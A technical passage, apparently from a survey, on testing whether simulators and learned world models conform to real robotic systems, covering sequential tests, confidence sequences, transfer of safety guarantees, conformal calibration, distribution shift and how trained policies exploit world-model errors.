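Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the engineer look after every pair. Wang and colleagues used it in another paper on hyperproperties and extended it to several probabilities at once. It compares how well two specific failure rates explain the data. Take 1%, which is just too high, and 0.1%, which would be comfortably low. Start with a score of 1 and update it after each pair:

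- after a success, multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, which is about 1.009
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, which is 0.1

The simulator passes if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected score after the next pair equals the current score, as in a fair bet. If the rate is higher, the expected score falls. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without going into debt, reaches 20 euros with probability at most 1/20. The test therefore passes a simulator whose failure rate is 1% or more at most 5% of the time, however often the engineer checks the score. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 pairs, compared with 299 pairs for a test that checks the results only once. Each failure adds about 255 to the number of successes needed.

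The weak point is the choice of the second rate. Wald's test normally requires an indifference region, here the rates between 0.1% and 1%, in which it may give either answer. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% conforms, but it passes only about half the time with this scoring. To choose the second rate well, the engineer has to know roughly how good the simulator is before testing it. Wang and colleagues said they chose the Clopper–Pearson test to avoid this requirement.

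With a confidence sequence, the engineer does not have to choose. It gives an interval after each observation, and with probability at least 95% all of these intervals contain the true value. The engineer can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. Kueffner and colleagues build one by keeping such a score for every possible failure rate. Before each pair, their method sets the alternative to the chance of failure predicted from the pairs so far. A rate is dropped from the interval once the score against it exceeds 20.

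The number of extra pairs this flexibility requires depends on how the method starts. The table compares how many failure-free pairs each method needs in order to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%.

| Method | Pairs without a failure |
|---|---|
| One look, fixed in advance | 299 |
| Score against a fixed alternative of 0.1% | 332 |
| First of many planned looks, with a divided error budget | 348 |
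| Score with a learned alternative, all rates equally likely at the start | 984 |

The last method needs many traces here because it starts by treating a failure rate of 90% as no less plausible than one of 0.1%. An engineer with some confidence in the simulator can start with a guess closer to zero. The starting guess affects only the number of traces needed, so a poor guess cannot make the test unsound.

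The third row uses an error budget. The engineer fixes a schedule of looks in advance and gives each one a share of the 5%, but otherwise leaves the original test unchanged. The shares sum to at most 5%, so the chance of an error at one or more looks is also at most 5%. One choice is to give look number i a share proportional to 1/i², which gives 3.0% to the first look, 0.8% to the second and 0.3% to the third.

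Kueffner and colleagues compared these repairs on benchmark models in which an agent chooses actions and chance decides what follows. Each method estimated the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. For each model, they divided each method's sample count by the best method's, then averaged these ratios over the models. The average was 1.3 for their own best method, a confidence sequence. It was 1.6 for Clopper–Pearson intervals computed at increasingly spaced checks, with the error budget divided among the checks, and 50 for the earlier sound method. The task differs from comparing pairs of traces, but the results suggest that soundness need not require many more samples and that a simple error budget achieves most of the reduction in samples.

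The same budget repairs the second test if the engineer combines it with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Suppose simulated runs are unlimited, the measured gap is 0.05 away from c, and the engineer looks after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 real runs, giving look i a share of the budget proportional to 1/i². The engineer then reaches a verdict at the fifth look, after 1,600 real runs, compared with 738 for a single look fixed in advance.

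The schedule of checks and the shares of permitted error have to be chosen together. If the engineer checks the results after every 100 real runs and halves the share each time, the permitted error shrinks so fast that it cancels the benefit of the additional runs. The uncertainty in the gap then never falls below about 0.059, so the test may never reach a verdict on a simulator whose gap is 0.05 away from c, however many times the robot docks.

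## Carrying a guarantee from the model to the real system

Once an engineer has evidence that a simulator conforms to a robot, results about the simulator can support conclusions about the robot, a step called transfer. The conclusion about the robot is usually weaker than the result about the simulator, because it concerns a more lenient requirement or holds with a lower probability.

### Relaxing the requirement

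If a simulated trace and a real trace stay within 3 cm of each other at every moment, and the simulated robot comes within 5 cm of the dock in the first ten seconds, then the real robot comes within 8 cm in that time. So ◇[0,10] (d ≤ 5) for the model gives ◇[0,10] (d ≤ 8) for the real system. To guarantee the original 5 cm requirement for the real robot, an engineer has to show ◇[0,10] (d ≤ 2) in simulation, a margin of 3 cm.

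Deshmukh and colleagues extend this to traces that also differ in timing. If the Skorokhod distance is less than ε, each threshold moves by the largest amount the compared quantity can change when every variable changes by up to ε. Time limits also move. If one event must follow another after 1 to 3 seconds and ε is 0.2, the relaxed limits are 0.6 and 3.4 seconds, because one event may come 0.2 s early and the other 0.2 s late. The rest of the formula stays the same because retiming preserves the order of events.

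When a requirement is loosened to carry it over to the real system, any condition that triggers it has to be tightened. Suppose the simulated robot returns to within 5 cm of its dock whenever its battery falls below 20%. With tolerances of 3 cm and 3 percentage points, the real robot is guaranteed to return to within 8 cm whenever its battery falls below 17%. The guarantee can't start at 20%, because when the real battery is at 19%, the simulated one might still be at 22%, where the simulated robot need not return. The general rule of Deshmukh and colleagues handles this correctly, but one of their worked examples loosens the trigger instead of tightening it.

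Hybrid conformance preserves less. The robot that swerves left and then right is hybrid conformant to the one that swerves right and then left, so no valid relaxation can preserve the order of the swerves. *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance* (Gazda and Mousavi, 2020) gives rules for relaxing a guarantee in this case. Thresholds move by ε, and a condition that holds from second a to second b in the model holds from a + τ to b − τ in the real system.

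Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos published earlier rules in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (2014). Gazda and Mousavi show that these are looser than necessary. In their example, two on-off signals have a sampling period slightly shorter than τ. One signal is on at the first and second samples after the start, and the other only at the third. The signals do not conform, because the first "on" has no partner within τ, but the second signal satisfies the relaxed version of every formula that is true of the first. The newer rules aim to exclude such cases by ensuring that, if two traces do not conform, some formula is true of one while its relaxed version is false of the other. An engineer can use that formula to see where the traces differ.

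### Adding up the failures

For random systems, Qin and colleagues combine a margin in the model with (ε, δ)-conformance. Let C(x) measure how well a trace x meets a requirement, for example its robustness. They assume that close traces have similar values of C:

|C(x) − C(y)| ≤ H · d(x, y)^γ

for some positive constants H and γ. Let X be a random model trace and Y a random real trace. Their Theorem 1 is

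if Pr(C(X) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ′ and Pr(d(X, Y) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,
then Pr(C(Y) ≥ c − Hε^γ) ≥ 1 − δ − δ′

The proof is short:

1. The model trace has a margin below c with probability at most δ′.
2. The two traces are more than ε apart with probability at most δ.
3. At least one of these failures occurs with probability at most δ + δ′. This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related.
4. If neither occurs, C(X) is at least c and C(Y) is at most Hε^γ lower, so C(Y) is at least c − Hε^γ.

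For STL robustness and pointwise distance, H and γ are both 1. Suppose the simulated robot comes within 1 cm of the dock, a margin of 4 cm, in 99% of runs, and the two traces in 95% of pairs stay within 3 cm of each other. The real robot then has a margin of at least 1 cm in at least 94% of runs. The proof works for any coupling, so the engineer may pair the traces in whatever way makes ε smallest.

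Qin and colleagues also apply the theorem with the Skorokhod distance, which requires a limit on how fast the traces can change. If one signal steps from 0 to 1 just after second 5 and another just before it, their Skorokhod distance is tiny, but only the first stays below 0.5 for all five seconds. If traces change at a rate of at most v, two traces at Skorokhod distance ε differ by at most (1 + v)ε at any moment, so H = 1 + v is enough.

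Their main example is the Dubins car, which models a vehicle as a point moving along a curve. They fixed the steering, compared two speed controllers, and required the car to pass through a series of 50 target regions. From 3,000 pairs of runs, they obtained ε = 0.7118 for δ = 0.05. If the first controller had a margin of 0.9 in 95% of runs, the second would have a margin of at least 0.9 − 0.7118 = 0.1882 in 90% of runs.

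The first controller's actual margin was only 0.30, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The table gives the results for three values of δ, with δ′ = 0.05 throughout.

| δ | Share of runs covered | ε | Guaranteed margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75% | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 85% | 0.66 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.71 | −0.41 | 0.11 |

In the measurements, the second controller met the requirement in at least 90% of runs, but this does not follow from the theorem. A distance counts movement in every direction, even towards the middle of a target region, and the theorem treats all of it as harmful.

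### Transferring a measure of risk

Qin and colleagues prove a second result for a risk measure R, which turns a random cost into one number. Here the cost is −C, the amount by which a run falls short of the requirement. With γ = 1,

R(−C(Y)) ≤ R(−C(X)) + H · R(d(X, Y))

The cost of the real run is at most the cost of the model run plus H times the distance. The result follows if R has three properties: a higher cost never has a lower risk, multiplying a cost by a constant multiplies its risk by the same constant, and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

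The conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst runs, has all three properties. Qin and colleagues say that the value-at-risk, which is the quantile, does too, but it can break the rule for sums. Suppose the simulated robot just reaches the required distance in 96% of runs and misses by 1 cm in the other 4%. The real robot matches it except in a different 4% of runs, where the real robot misses by 1 cm. At the 95% level, the simulated shortfall and the distance between the two robots both have a value-at-risk of 0. But the real robot misses by 1 cm in 8% of runs, so its shortfall has a value-at-risk of 1 cm. Theorem 1 gives a correct statement here because it lowers the level to 92%.

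### Transfer without a margin

c-approximate conformance transfers a probability directly. If a requirement in the chosen set holds with probability P in the model, it holds with probability greater than P − c in the real system. Suppose the simulated robot docks within ten seconds in 99% of runs and c is 0.05. The real robot then docks in time in more than 94% of runs. The engineer does not have to relax the requirement or find a margin.

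The result covers only the requirements in the set that Wang and colleagues call Φ, so a test of docking times gives no information about collisions. The result also does not cover combinations of requirements in the set. Suppose the simulated and real robots each dock on time in half their runs and avoid the wall in half their runs. In simulation these are the same runs, but the real robot avoids the wall only when it fails to dock on time. Each requirement has the same probability for both robots, but the simulated robot meets both requirements in 50% of runs and the real one never does.

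If two requirements are each very likely to hold, they are also likely to hold together. For example, if each holds in more than 94% of real runs, both hold in more than 88%. This bound soon becomes useless for a long list of requirements, though, and the engineer would do better to include the combined requirement in the set.

### Estimating the distance from calibration pairs

To apply Theorem 1, the engineer needs a value of ε for the chosen δ. Qin and colleagues obtain it with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one:

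1. Record k calibration pairs, each with one model trace and one real trace, and compute the k distances.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (k + 1)(1 − δ), round it up, and take the distance with that rank as ε.

If the pairs are independent draws from the same distribution, a new pair's distance is equally likely to take any rank among all k + 1 distances. It is therefore at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 3,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, ε is the 2,851st smallest distance. With the same δ and fewer than 19 pairs, the required rank is larger than k, so the method gives no finite bound.

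The calibration theorem also describes the two traces within a pair as independent draws, but the Dubins-car pairs evidently shared a starting point. The car can start anywhere in a 1-by-1 square, and two independent starting points are within 0.71 of each other only about 76% of the time, so 95% of independent pairs could not have stayed within 0.71 for the whole run. Sharing a starting point is harmless because only the pairs have to be independent of one another.

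The 95% is an average over the random draws of both the calibration pairs and the new pair. With 19 calibration pairs, ε is the largest distance seen, and there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that it covers less than 95% of future pairs. The engineer cannot tell whether that has happened. The counting test needs 59 pairs because it requires 95% confidence that the particular ε covers 95% of pairs. With 3,000 calibration pairs, the difference hardly matters because the true coverage will usually be between 94.2% and 95.8%.

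The share covered by one calibration set follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on values from 0 to 1. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses the same family to certify a controller from runs in its deployment environment. After N runs with k failures, the distribution is Beta(N − k, k + 1), and its 5% point is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of safety.

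The guarantee also averages over starting positions and other inputs. If 4% of runs start in a far corner, the simulator can be wrong in every one of them and still pass at δ = 0.05. The engineer also has to choose the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until ε is small enough would repeat the error of checking the results too often.

### Aircraft, lane keeping and spacecraft

Qin and colleagues tried the method on three more pairs of systems, all simulated:

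- **F-16.** They changed the controller gains in a 13-dimensional aircraft model, whose centre of gravity varied at random. The aircraft had to stay at or above an altitude of 1,000. For δ = 0.05, ε was 200.
- **Lane keeping.** Two learned controllers steered a car through a 180-degree left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre, and ε was 1.88.
- **Spacecraft.** Two controllers steered a spacecraft towards another one within a cone-shaped region. Here ε was 0.18.

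The table shows the risk version applied to all four studies. Each risk is an average over the worst 1% of runs, or the worst 5% for the Dubins car. A positive value means these worst runs violate the requirement on average.

| Study | First system's risk | Risk of the distance | Bound for the second system | Second system's measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
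| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| Lane keeping | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

All four bounds hold, but none guarantees that the second system meets its requirement. Qin and colleagues conclude that engineers can feasibly use the method to limit the loss of safety when they change a controller, but these results don't support that for the margins they tested. The F-16 bound is especially loose, because changing the gains didn't change the measured risk. The distance is the largest gap at any point in the flight, while the requirement depends only on the lowest point.

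The spacecraft data have another problem. The 10,000 runs came from 100 starting states, each combined with 100 noise samples, and were then split into 7,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing. Runs that share a starting state are not independent. The test runs came from the same 100 states as the calibration runs, so the reported coverage of 97% is weak evidence of coverage for new starting states.

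Each calibration pair needs a run of the real system, and those runs also show directly how often the system meets the requirement. In the Dubins study, this direct check showed a positive margin that the theorem failed to establish. Transfer is more useful when there are many requirements, or when an engineer adds new ones later. Staying within ε is a single event, so its failure probability δ is the same for every requirement, including one that an engineer chooses after looking at the data. Direct checks of a hundred requirements would have to divide the permitted error among them.

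### A bound that covers every input

An average over inputs is not enough if an adversary can choose the input. Under the stricter definition of Qin and colleagues, which covers even the worst input, the argument of Theorem 1 also transfers the worst-case margin. The difficulty is to establish such conformance from data, for which they propose this procedure:

1. Choose a grid of inputs such that every possible input lies within κ of a grid point.
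2. Calibrate a separate bound at each grid point, with failure probability δ.
3. Take the largest of these bounds and call it Z.
4. Add Lκ, where L is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on how fast the distance between the traces can change as the input changes.

Their Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Z + Lκ bounds the distance for all inputs simultaneously. The proof shows only that the bound holds with that probability for each input separately.

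Two inputs are enough for a counterexample. A robot can start to the left or right of its dock. The left side of the floor is wet on 8% of days, and the right side is wet on a different 8%. The real and simulated robots drift 10 cm apart if they start on the wet side, and otherwise move identically. Let δ be 0.1. With 1,000 calibration pairs for each start, about 920 distances are zero, so the bound for each start is almost certainly zero, and so is Z. The grid contains both possible inputs, so κ can be as small as we like and Lκ is negligible. The theorem then implies that the distance from the worse start is practically zero on at least 90% of days, but it is 10 cm on 16% of days. With twelve starting points, each with its own 8% of days, the distance from the worst start would be 10 cm on 96% of days.

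The procedure gives a correct bound against an adversary who must choose the start before knowing which side is wet. If the adversary can look at the floor first, the engineer can correct the bound by dividing δ among the grid points. With 25 points and δ = 0.05, each gets 0.002, which requires at least 499 pairs per point. Qin and colleagues had 650 per point in their Dubins study, which was enough for this correction, but they would have had to use the largest distance at each point instead of roughly the 32nd largest.

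The second gap is that L is rarely known. Qin and colleagues estimate it by drawing random pairs of inputs and taking a high quantile of the slopes between them. This quantile bounds the next random slope with high probability, but the largest slope can exceed it. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the distance is zero except for a peak of height 10 and width 0.01. At most 2% of random pairs have an input in the peak, so at least 98% of the slopes are zero, and the estimated 95% quantile will usually be zero. If it is zero and the peak lies between two grid points, the procedure returns a bound of zero, although the worst distance is 10.

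The conference version (Qin et al., Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design, 2023) has the same theorem and proof, so both gaps remain.

The paper's experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it drew a new starting position for each run instead of looking for the worst start under the same noise. The square of starting positions was divided into 25 cells, which gave Z = 0.7562 and Lκ = 0.0687, for a bound of 0.8249. In fresh runs from random starting positions, the distance stayed below this bound in at least 99.96% of cases. The grid term Lκ also looks too small. Each cell has sides of length 0.2, so its corners are 0.14 from its centre, but the paper uses κ = 0.02. That is the square of the distance, so a square root may be missing. With κ = 0.14 and the same L, the grid term would be about 0.49.

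Other work makes the Lipschitz constant an explicit assumption. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a neural network on a finite set of states and inputs to bound the gap between simulator and reality. It then extends the bound to every state and input by adding a term that depends on the spacing of the data and the Lipschitz constants. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that guarantees from random samples allow a small probability of violation even when the system is deterministic, whereas a Lipschitz constant can remove that allowance.

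However, the assumption is hard to check. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) suggests estimating the constants from a finite amount of data from the unknown system, but without further assumptions, such data cannot rule out a steeper change between the measured points. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* allows for noise and gives an explicit probability that its bound fails, but the bound still depends on a Lipschitz constant.

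### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal calibration assumes that the next pair comes from the same distribution as the calibration pairs. This assumption can fail, for example when a robot calibrated on a dry floor later works on a wet one. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a case where the mismatch is unavoidable. The task is to find a spacecraft's position and orientation from images, but reliable labels exist only for synthetic images. The neural network makes larger errors on real images, so a threshold calibrated on synthetic ones is too small. The predicted regions still have a plausible size and shape, so the failure is easy to miss.

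If the engineer can bound the shift, a simple correction is available. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) shows that a region calibrated to contain 95% of simulated traces contains at least 95% − τ of real ones, where τ now stands for the largest permitted shift between the distributions. If the shift is below 0.15, the region still contains at least 80% of real traces. The same reasoning applies to ε if τ is a total variation distance, because no event's probability can then change by more than τ. To keep 95% coverage under a shift of 0.04, the engineer calibrates for 99%, which raises the minimum number of pairs from 19 to 99. With a shift of 0.05 or more, this correction gives no finite bound at the 95% level.

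*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) uses this kind of robust calibration to plan safe motion. A diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic samples, produces data for the new environment, and the calibration allows for the difference between generated and real data. In the ORCA simulator, the plans stayed safe under several kinds of shift. The allowance can be relied on only if the diffusion model's error stays within the assumed limit.

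Reweighting relies on a different assumption, that the robot's behavior under given conditions stays the same and only the frequency of those conditions changes. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to calibration traces that resemble those expected in deployment. Suppose half the calibration pairs come from rough floors, but the robot will spend 90% of its time on them. Each rough-floor pair then counts 1.8 times and each smooth-floor pair 0.2 times. If worn wheels change how the robot moves on the same floor, reweighting the old pairs cannot correct for it.

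Engineers can also measure the simulator's error and correct for it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) contrasts methods that assume a limit on this error with SureSim, which measures it in paired trials, such as moving the same red box from the same starting position in simulation and reality. SureSim works best with a simulator whose error is as constant as possible, even if that error is large. In the docking example, the simulated robot stops 4.5 cm from the dock and the real one stops at 5.5 cm. Theorem 1 subtracts 1 cm from the margin, and would do the same if the real robot stopped 1 cm closer than the simulated one. Paired trials would show the direction of the error as well as its size.

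Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, go further and give a safety guarantee that does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. Their method, Dejavu, uses tests to decide whether to deploy each new version of a policy trained in simulation. A poor simulator makes the method need more real data, but it does not make an unsafe deployment more likely. The permitted failure probabilities of all the tests add up to a finite total, so the guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of updates. Tangri and Calliess evaluated the method on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

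## Environments that respond to the agent's actions

The tests described so far fix the input in advance or draw it from a known distribution. An agent, however, chooses each action based on what it has observed, so its policy determines which parts of the environment a run will reach. A model may be accurate on the parts one policy reaches but wrong on those another reaches.

### A door that the test policy never opens

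Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor that ends in a door, with a lift shaft behind it. Engineers trained a world model on recordings in which nobody opened the door, and the model predicts that the corridor continues beyond it. The test policy drives up and down the corridor without opening the door. An engineer compares 10,000 simulated runs with 10,000 real ones and finds no difference. A million more would show none either, because the two distributions of traces are identical under this policy (their total variation distance is 0). Under a policy that opens the door and drives on, the simulated robot always arrives safely and the real one always falls, so the distance is 1.

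Reweighting the calibration traces cannot repair this, since none of them includes an open door. A statement of conformance therefore has to name the policies it covers. Let M^π and R^π be the distributions of traces when policy π acts in the model and in the real system, where a trace now records the actions as well as the observations. Conformance over a set Π of policies then requires that

for every π in Π, some coupling of M^π and R^π keeps the two traces within ε with probability at least 1 − δ

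The corridor model conforms if Π contains only the test policy, but does not conform if Π contains every policy. The logic of Ábrahám and colleagues already quantifies over schedulers, which are policies.

It may be possible to avoid policies by checking every fixed sequence of actions instead. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, by Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), defines correctness this way for a digital twin, a simulation that predicts how a real process will respond to interventions. A twin is interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions and almost every starting observation, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones. They note that the agreement then extends to policies that react to observations.

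This works for exact agreement but not for agreement within a tolerance. Suppose the corridor has 100 doors, and each morning a light comes on above one of them at random. The lit door opens onto the shaft and the others onto rooms, but the model predicts a room behind every door. Any plan that fixes the door in advance reaches the shaft in 1% of runs, so the model passes for δ = 0.01. A policy that chooses the lit door reaches the shaft in every run. The all-inputs theorem of Qin and colleagues fails for the same reason.

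### How errors build up over a run

Nobody can run every policy, but a bound on single steps covers all of them at once. Suppose that after any history, and for any next action, some coupling makes the model's next observation equal the real one except with probability η. Now run any policy in both systems:

1. Both runs start from the same observation.
2. While the two histories agree, the policy chooses the same action in both. (If the policy randomises, both runs use the same random numbers.)
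3. The next observations then agree with probability at least 1 − η.
4. After T steps, the traces are still identical with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ.

The runs may therefore diverge with probability up to 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. For η = 0.001 and T = 1,000 steps, this bound is 63%. Keeping it below 5% over the same number of steps requires an η of about 0.00005.

Some systems reach the bound exactly. If a real machine breaks down with probability 0.001 at each step and the simulated one never does, 63% of real runs of 1,000 steps contain a breakdown and no simulated run does.

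For most systems the bound is loose, partly because η is the worst error anywhere. For one particular policy, an engineer can add up the average errors in the situations that policy actually visits, which for a robot that keeps away from the door may be tiny. The bound also treats any difference as permanent, whereas many machines correct small disturbances. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 1 mm, and the existing gap between the simulated and the real robot is multiplied by at most L at each step. After T steps the gap is at most

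1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹ millimetres

For L = 0.9 this never exceeds 1 cm, however long the run. For L = 1 it reaches 1 m after 1,000 steps, and for L = 1.01 it reaches about 2 km, which is too large to be useful to the engineer. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) find a similar dependence for the total reward an agent collects in *On Training in Imagination*. Their bound on the reward error tightens when the learned dynamics, the learned reward model and the policy are all less sensitive to small changes.

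An agent that observes the real result of each action and then replans needs the model to be accurate only over the steps it plans ahead. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, and suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning are the reason. But this result comes from one task, with ten test episodes for each of three trained agents. Replanning helped less in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). Giving the planner a new observation after every action, instead of having it rely on its own predictions after the first observation, raised its success rate from 23% to 30% when it looked five steps ahead and from 36% to 52% when it looked thirty steps ahead.

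The step-by-step argument is hard to apply to world models that generate video. No generated frame exactly equals what the camera would have recorded, so the histories disagree from the first step, and only a version of the argument with a tolerance applies. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a model takes its own generated frames as input, which amplifies small early errors. A test that always starts from real frames and predicts one step ahead would miss this amplification.

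### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A model's average error is a poor guide once engineers train an agent inside the model. Suppose they compare 100 policies that each succeed in 50% of runs on the real system, and the model's estimates of those rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the policy with the largest overestimate will appear to succeed in about 62% of runs, although it is no better than the others.

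Training is a stronger search than a choice among 100, because every update moves the policy towards whatever the model rewards. It also favours errors that make an action look better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut behind the door, the agent learns to go through, whereas if it wrongly predicts a disaster, the agent stays away and the error does little harm beyond a lost opportunity.

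*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first earns more reward in reality and the second earns more in the model. The paper proves that this is practically unavoidable in environments with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains every small variation of some policy, any model whose ranking of the set differs from the real one will reverse at least one pair, except in the trivial case where all policies earn the same. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

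The reversal may be negligible, so the paper also bounds its size. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let later rewards count for less by a constant factor γ per step, which gives an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the one-step total variation distance is at most η, the model and reality cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than

m = h(h − 1) / (1/η + h − 1)

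For η = 0.001 and a horizon of 33 steps, m is about 1. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, it is about 500, half the largest possible total reward. The bound is tight, so no smaller bound follows from η alone. An engineer choosing between policies needs a model that ranks them correctly, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends judging learned environments by whether they preserve these rankings.

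*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest physical example. They trained a humanoid robot's policy to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a world model learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play by the real robot. In one imagined run, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. A test on ordinary recordings would probably not emphasise either error, because people who handle boxes do not try to lift them from a distance.

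Amigo and colleagues ran these exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of the runs. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of extra data. The policy they finally deployed succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations did only slightly worse, succeeding in 7 of 10, but it had no model to exploit.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much it matters whose behaviour the training data records. They used a world model in place of the environment to improve a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The "real" environment was itself a simulator, LIBERO. The policy's success rate kept rising in the model but lagged behind in the environment. The table gives the final success rates in the environment, averaged over two sets of tasks.

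| Data for the world model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training in a world model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand runs of the improved policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand more runs of the original policy. The extra data helped most when it came from situations the new policy encountered. An imperfect model was still far better than none. *GroundedDream* (2026) found the same on real robots, where training in an unaligned world model raised success by 8 points and training in a version aligned with real data raised it by 20.

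*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies mazes, where every error is easy to locate. Models trained on 500 recorded moves predicted 84% to 88% of moves correctly, and an agent can use the remaining errors to walk through walls. The method corrects the models using judgments of which of two imagined runs is more realistic, concentrating on moves about which the model is uncertain. With 1,600 such comparisons, accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%. Judging which run is better at the task would have made the models worse, because a run that cuts through a wall reaches the goal sooner. A program with access to the true maze made the judgments, so the experiment does not show how well people would make them.

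Engineers can also search for errors deliberately, much as Abbas and colleagues search for the worst input. *PROWL* (2026) trains a policy whose reward is the world model's prediction error, then uses the failures it finds to improve the model. When the policy could depart far from ordinary behaviour, it swung the camera rapidly, which produced large errors that were of little use for improving the model. A penalty for departing from a reference policy suppressed this behaviour.

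### Input-output conformance

Computer scientists had a theory of testing for reactive systems long before learned world models. Tretmans's *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* describes both the specification and the implementation as systems that move between states by receiving inputs and producing outputs. The implementation must accept every input at any time. Silence counts as an output, called quiescence. For example, a cash machine should stay silent until someone inserts a card, but it is faulty if it stays silent after receiving a valid card and code.

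The relation that grew out of this work is input-output conformance, or ioco. Write out(I after σ) for the outputs, including silence, that the implementation I may produce after the sequence σ of inputs and outputs, and use the same notation for the specification S. Then I conforms to S if

out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ) for every sequence σ that S allows

So the implementation may never surprise an observer who knows the specification, but it need not show every behaviour that the specification permits.

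A test case in this theory is a small policy. At each step it supplies an input, waits for an output or stops, and this choice can depend on what it has observed so far. The system fails the test if it produces an output the specification doesn't allow. *Tester versus Bug* (2018) therefore treats testing as a game between the tester and the system. Tretmans gives an algorithm for generating test cases from the specification and proves that they are sound and exhaustive, meaning that a conforming system passes all of them and every other system can fail at least one. A specification with loops has infinitely many test cases, so a tester can run only some of them.

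The theory assumes that some input-output system of the required kind adequately describes the implementation, which *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls the testing hypothesis. If the specification does not mention opening the door, no allowed sequence contains that action, and the implementation may do anything afterwards. That is reasonable for a partial specification, but if a world model makes predictions about the open door, conformance testing should check them.

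Ioco checks which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. *ioco theory for probabilistic automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) extended it to probabilities as pioco. Their fuller account, *Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (2018), uses a music player as an example. After someone presses "shuffle", the specification requires each of two songs to play with probability 0.5 every time. One faulty player chooses them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Another chooses fairly which song to play first but then strictly alternates.

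The tester runs each test case many times, counts how often each trace occurs and compares the counts with the expected ones by a chi-squared test:

χ² = sum over all traces of (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the tester presses "shuffle" 100 times and the two songs come up 40 and 60 times. The expected counts are 50 and 50, so χ² = 100/50 + 100/50 = 4. The player fails, because this is just above 3.84, the limit for two possible traces at the 5% level. The alternating player passes this test because its first song is fair, but it fails when each trace contains two songs. The four possible pairs should then be equally likely, but this player never plays the same song twice in a row, so 20 runs give a χ² of at least 20, well above the limit of 7.81.

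Testing is harder when the specification leaves some choices open, such as whether a user rolls a fair or a loaded die. The tester sees only the resulting frequencies, not how anyone made the choices, and so must check whether some policy for making them would explain the frequencies. The system fails only if no policy would.

Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that a correct system passes, up to the chosen error level, and that with enough runs the method detects any deviation. This suits a protocol or a coin-tossing procedure, such as Knuth and Yao's die in one of their case studies, where the specified probabilities are supposed to be exact. The method suits a world model less well because, like the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it will reject every imperfect model once the sample is large enough. For testing world models, the useful part of the theory is its test cases, which react to the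 system's outputs.

### What logged behaviour can refute

Testing a model against existing logs instead of running new trials can mislead, even if the logs include the open door, because whoever opened it may have known something that the logs omit. Suppose staff open the door only when they hear the lift arrive, and the log has no sound. Every recorded opening then leads to a waiting lift, so a model that always predicts a lift fits the log perfectly. A robot that relies on this model could open the door when no lift is there and fall down the shaft.

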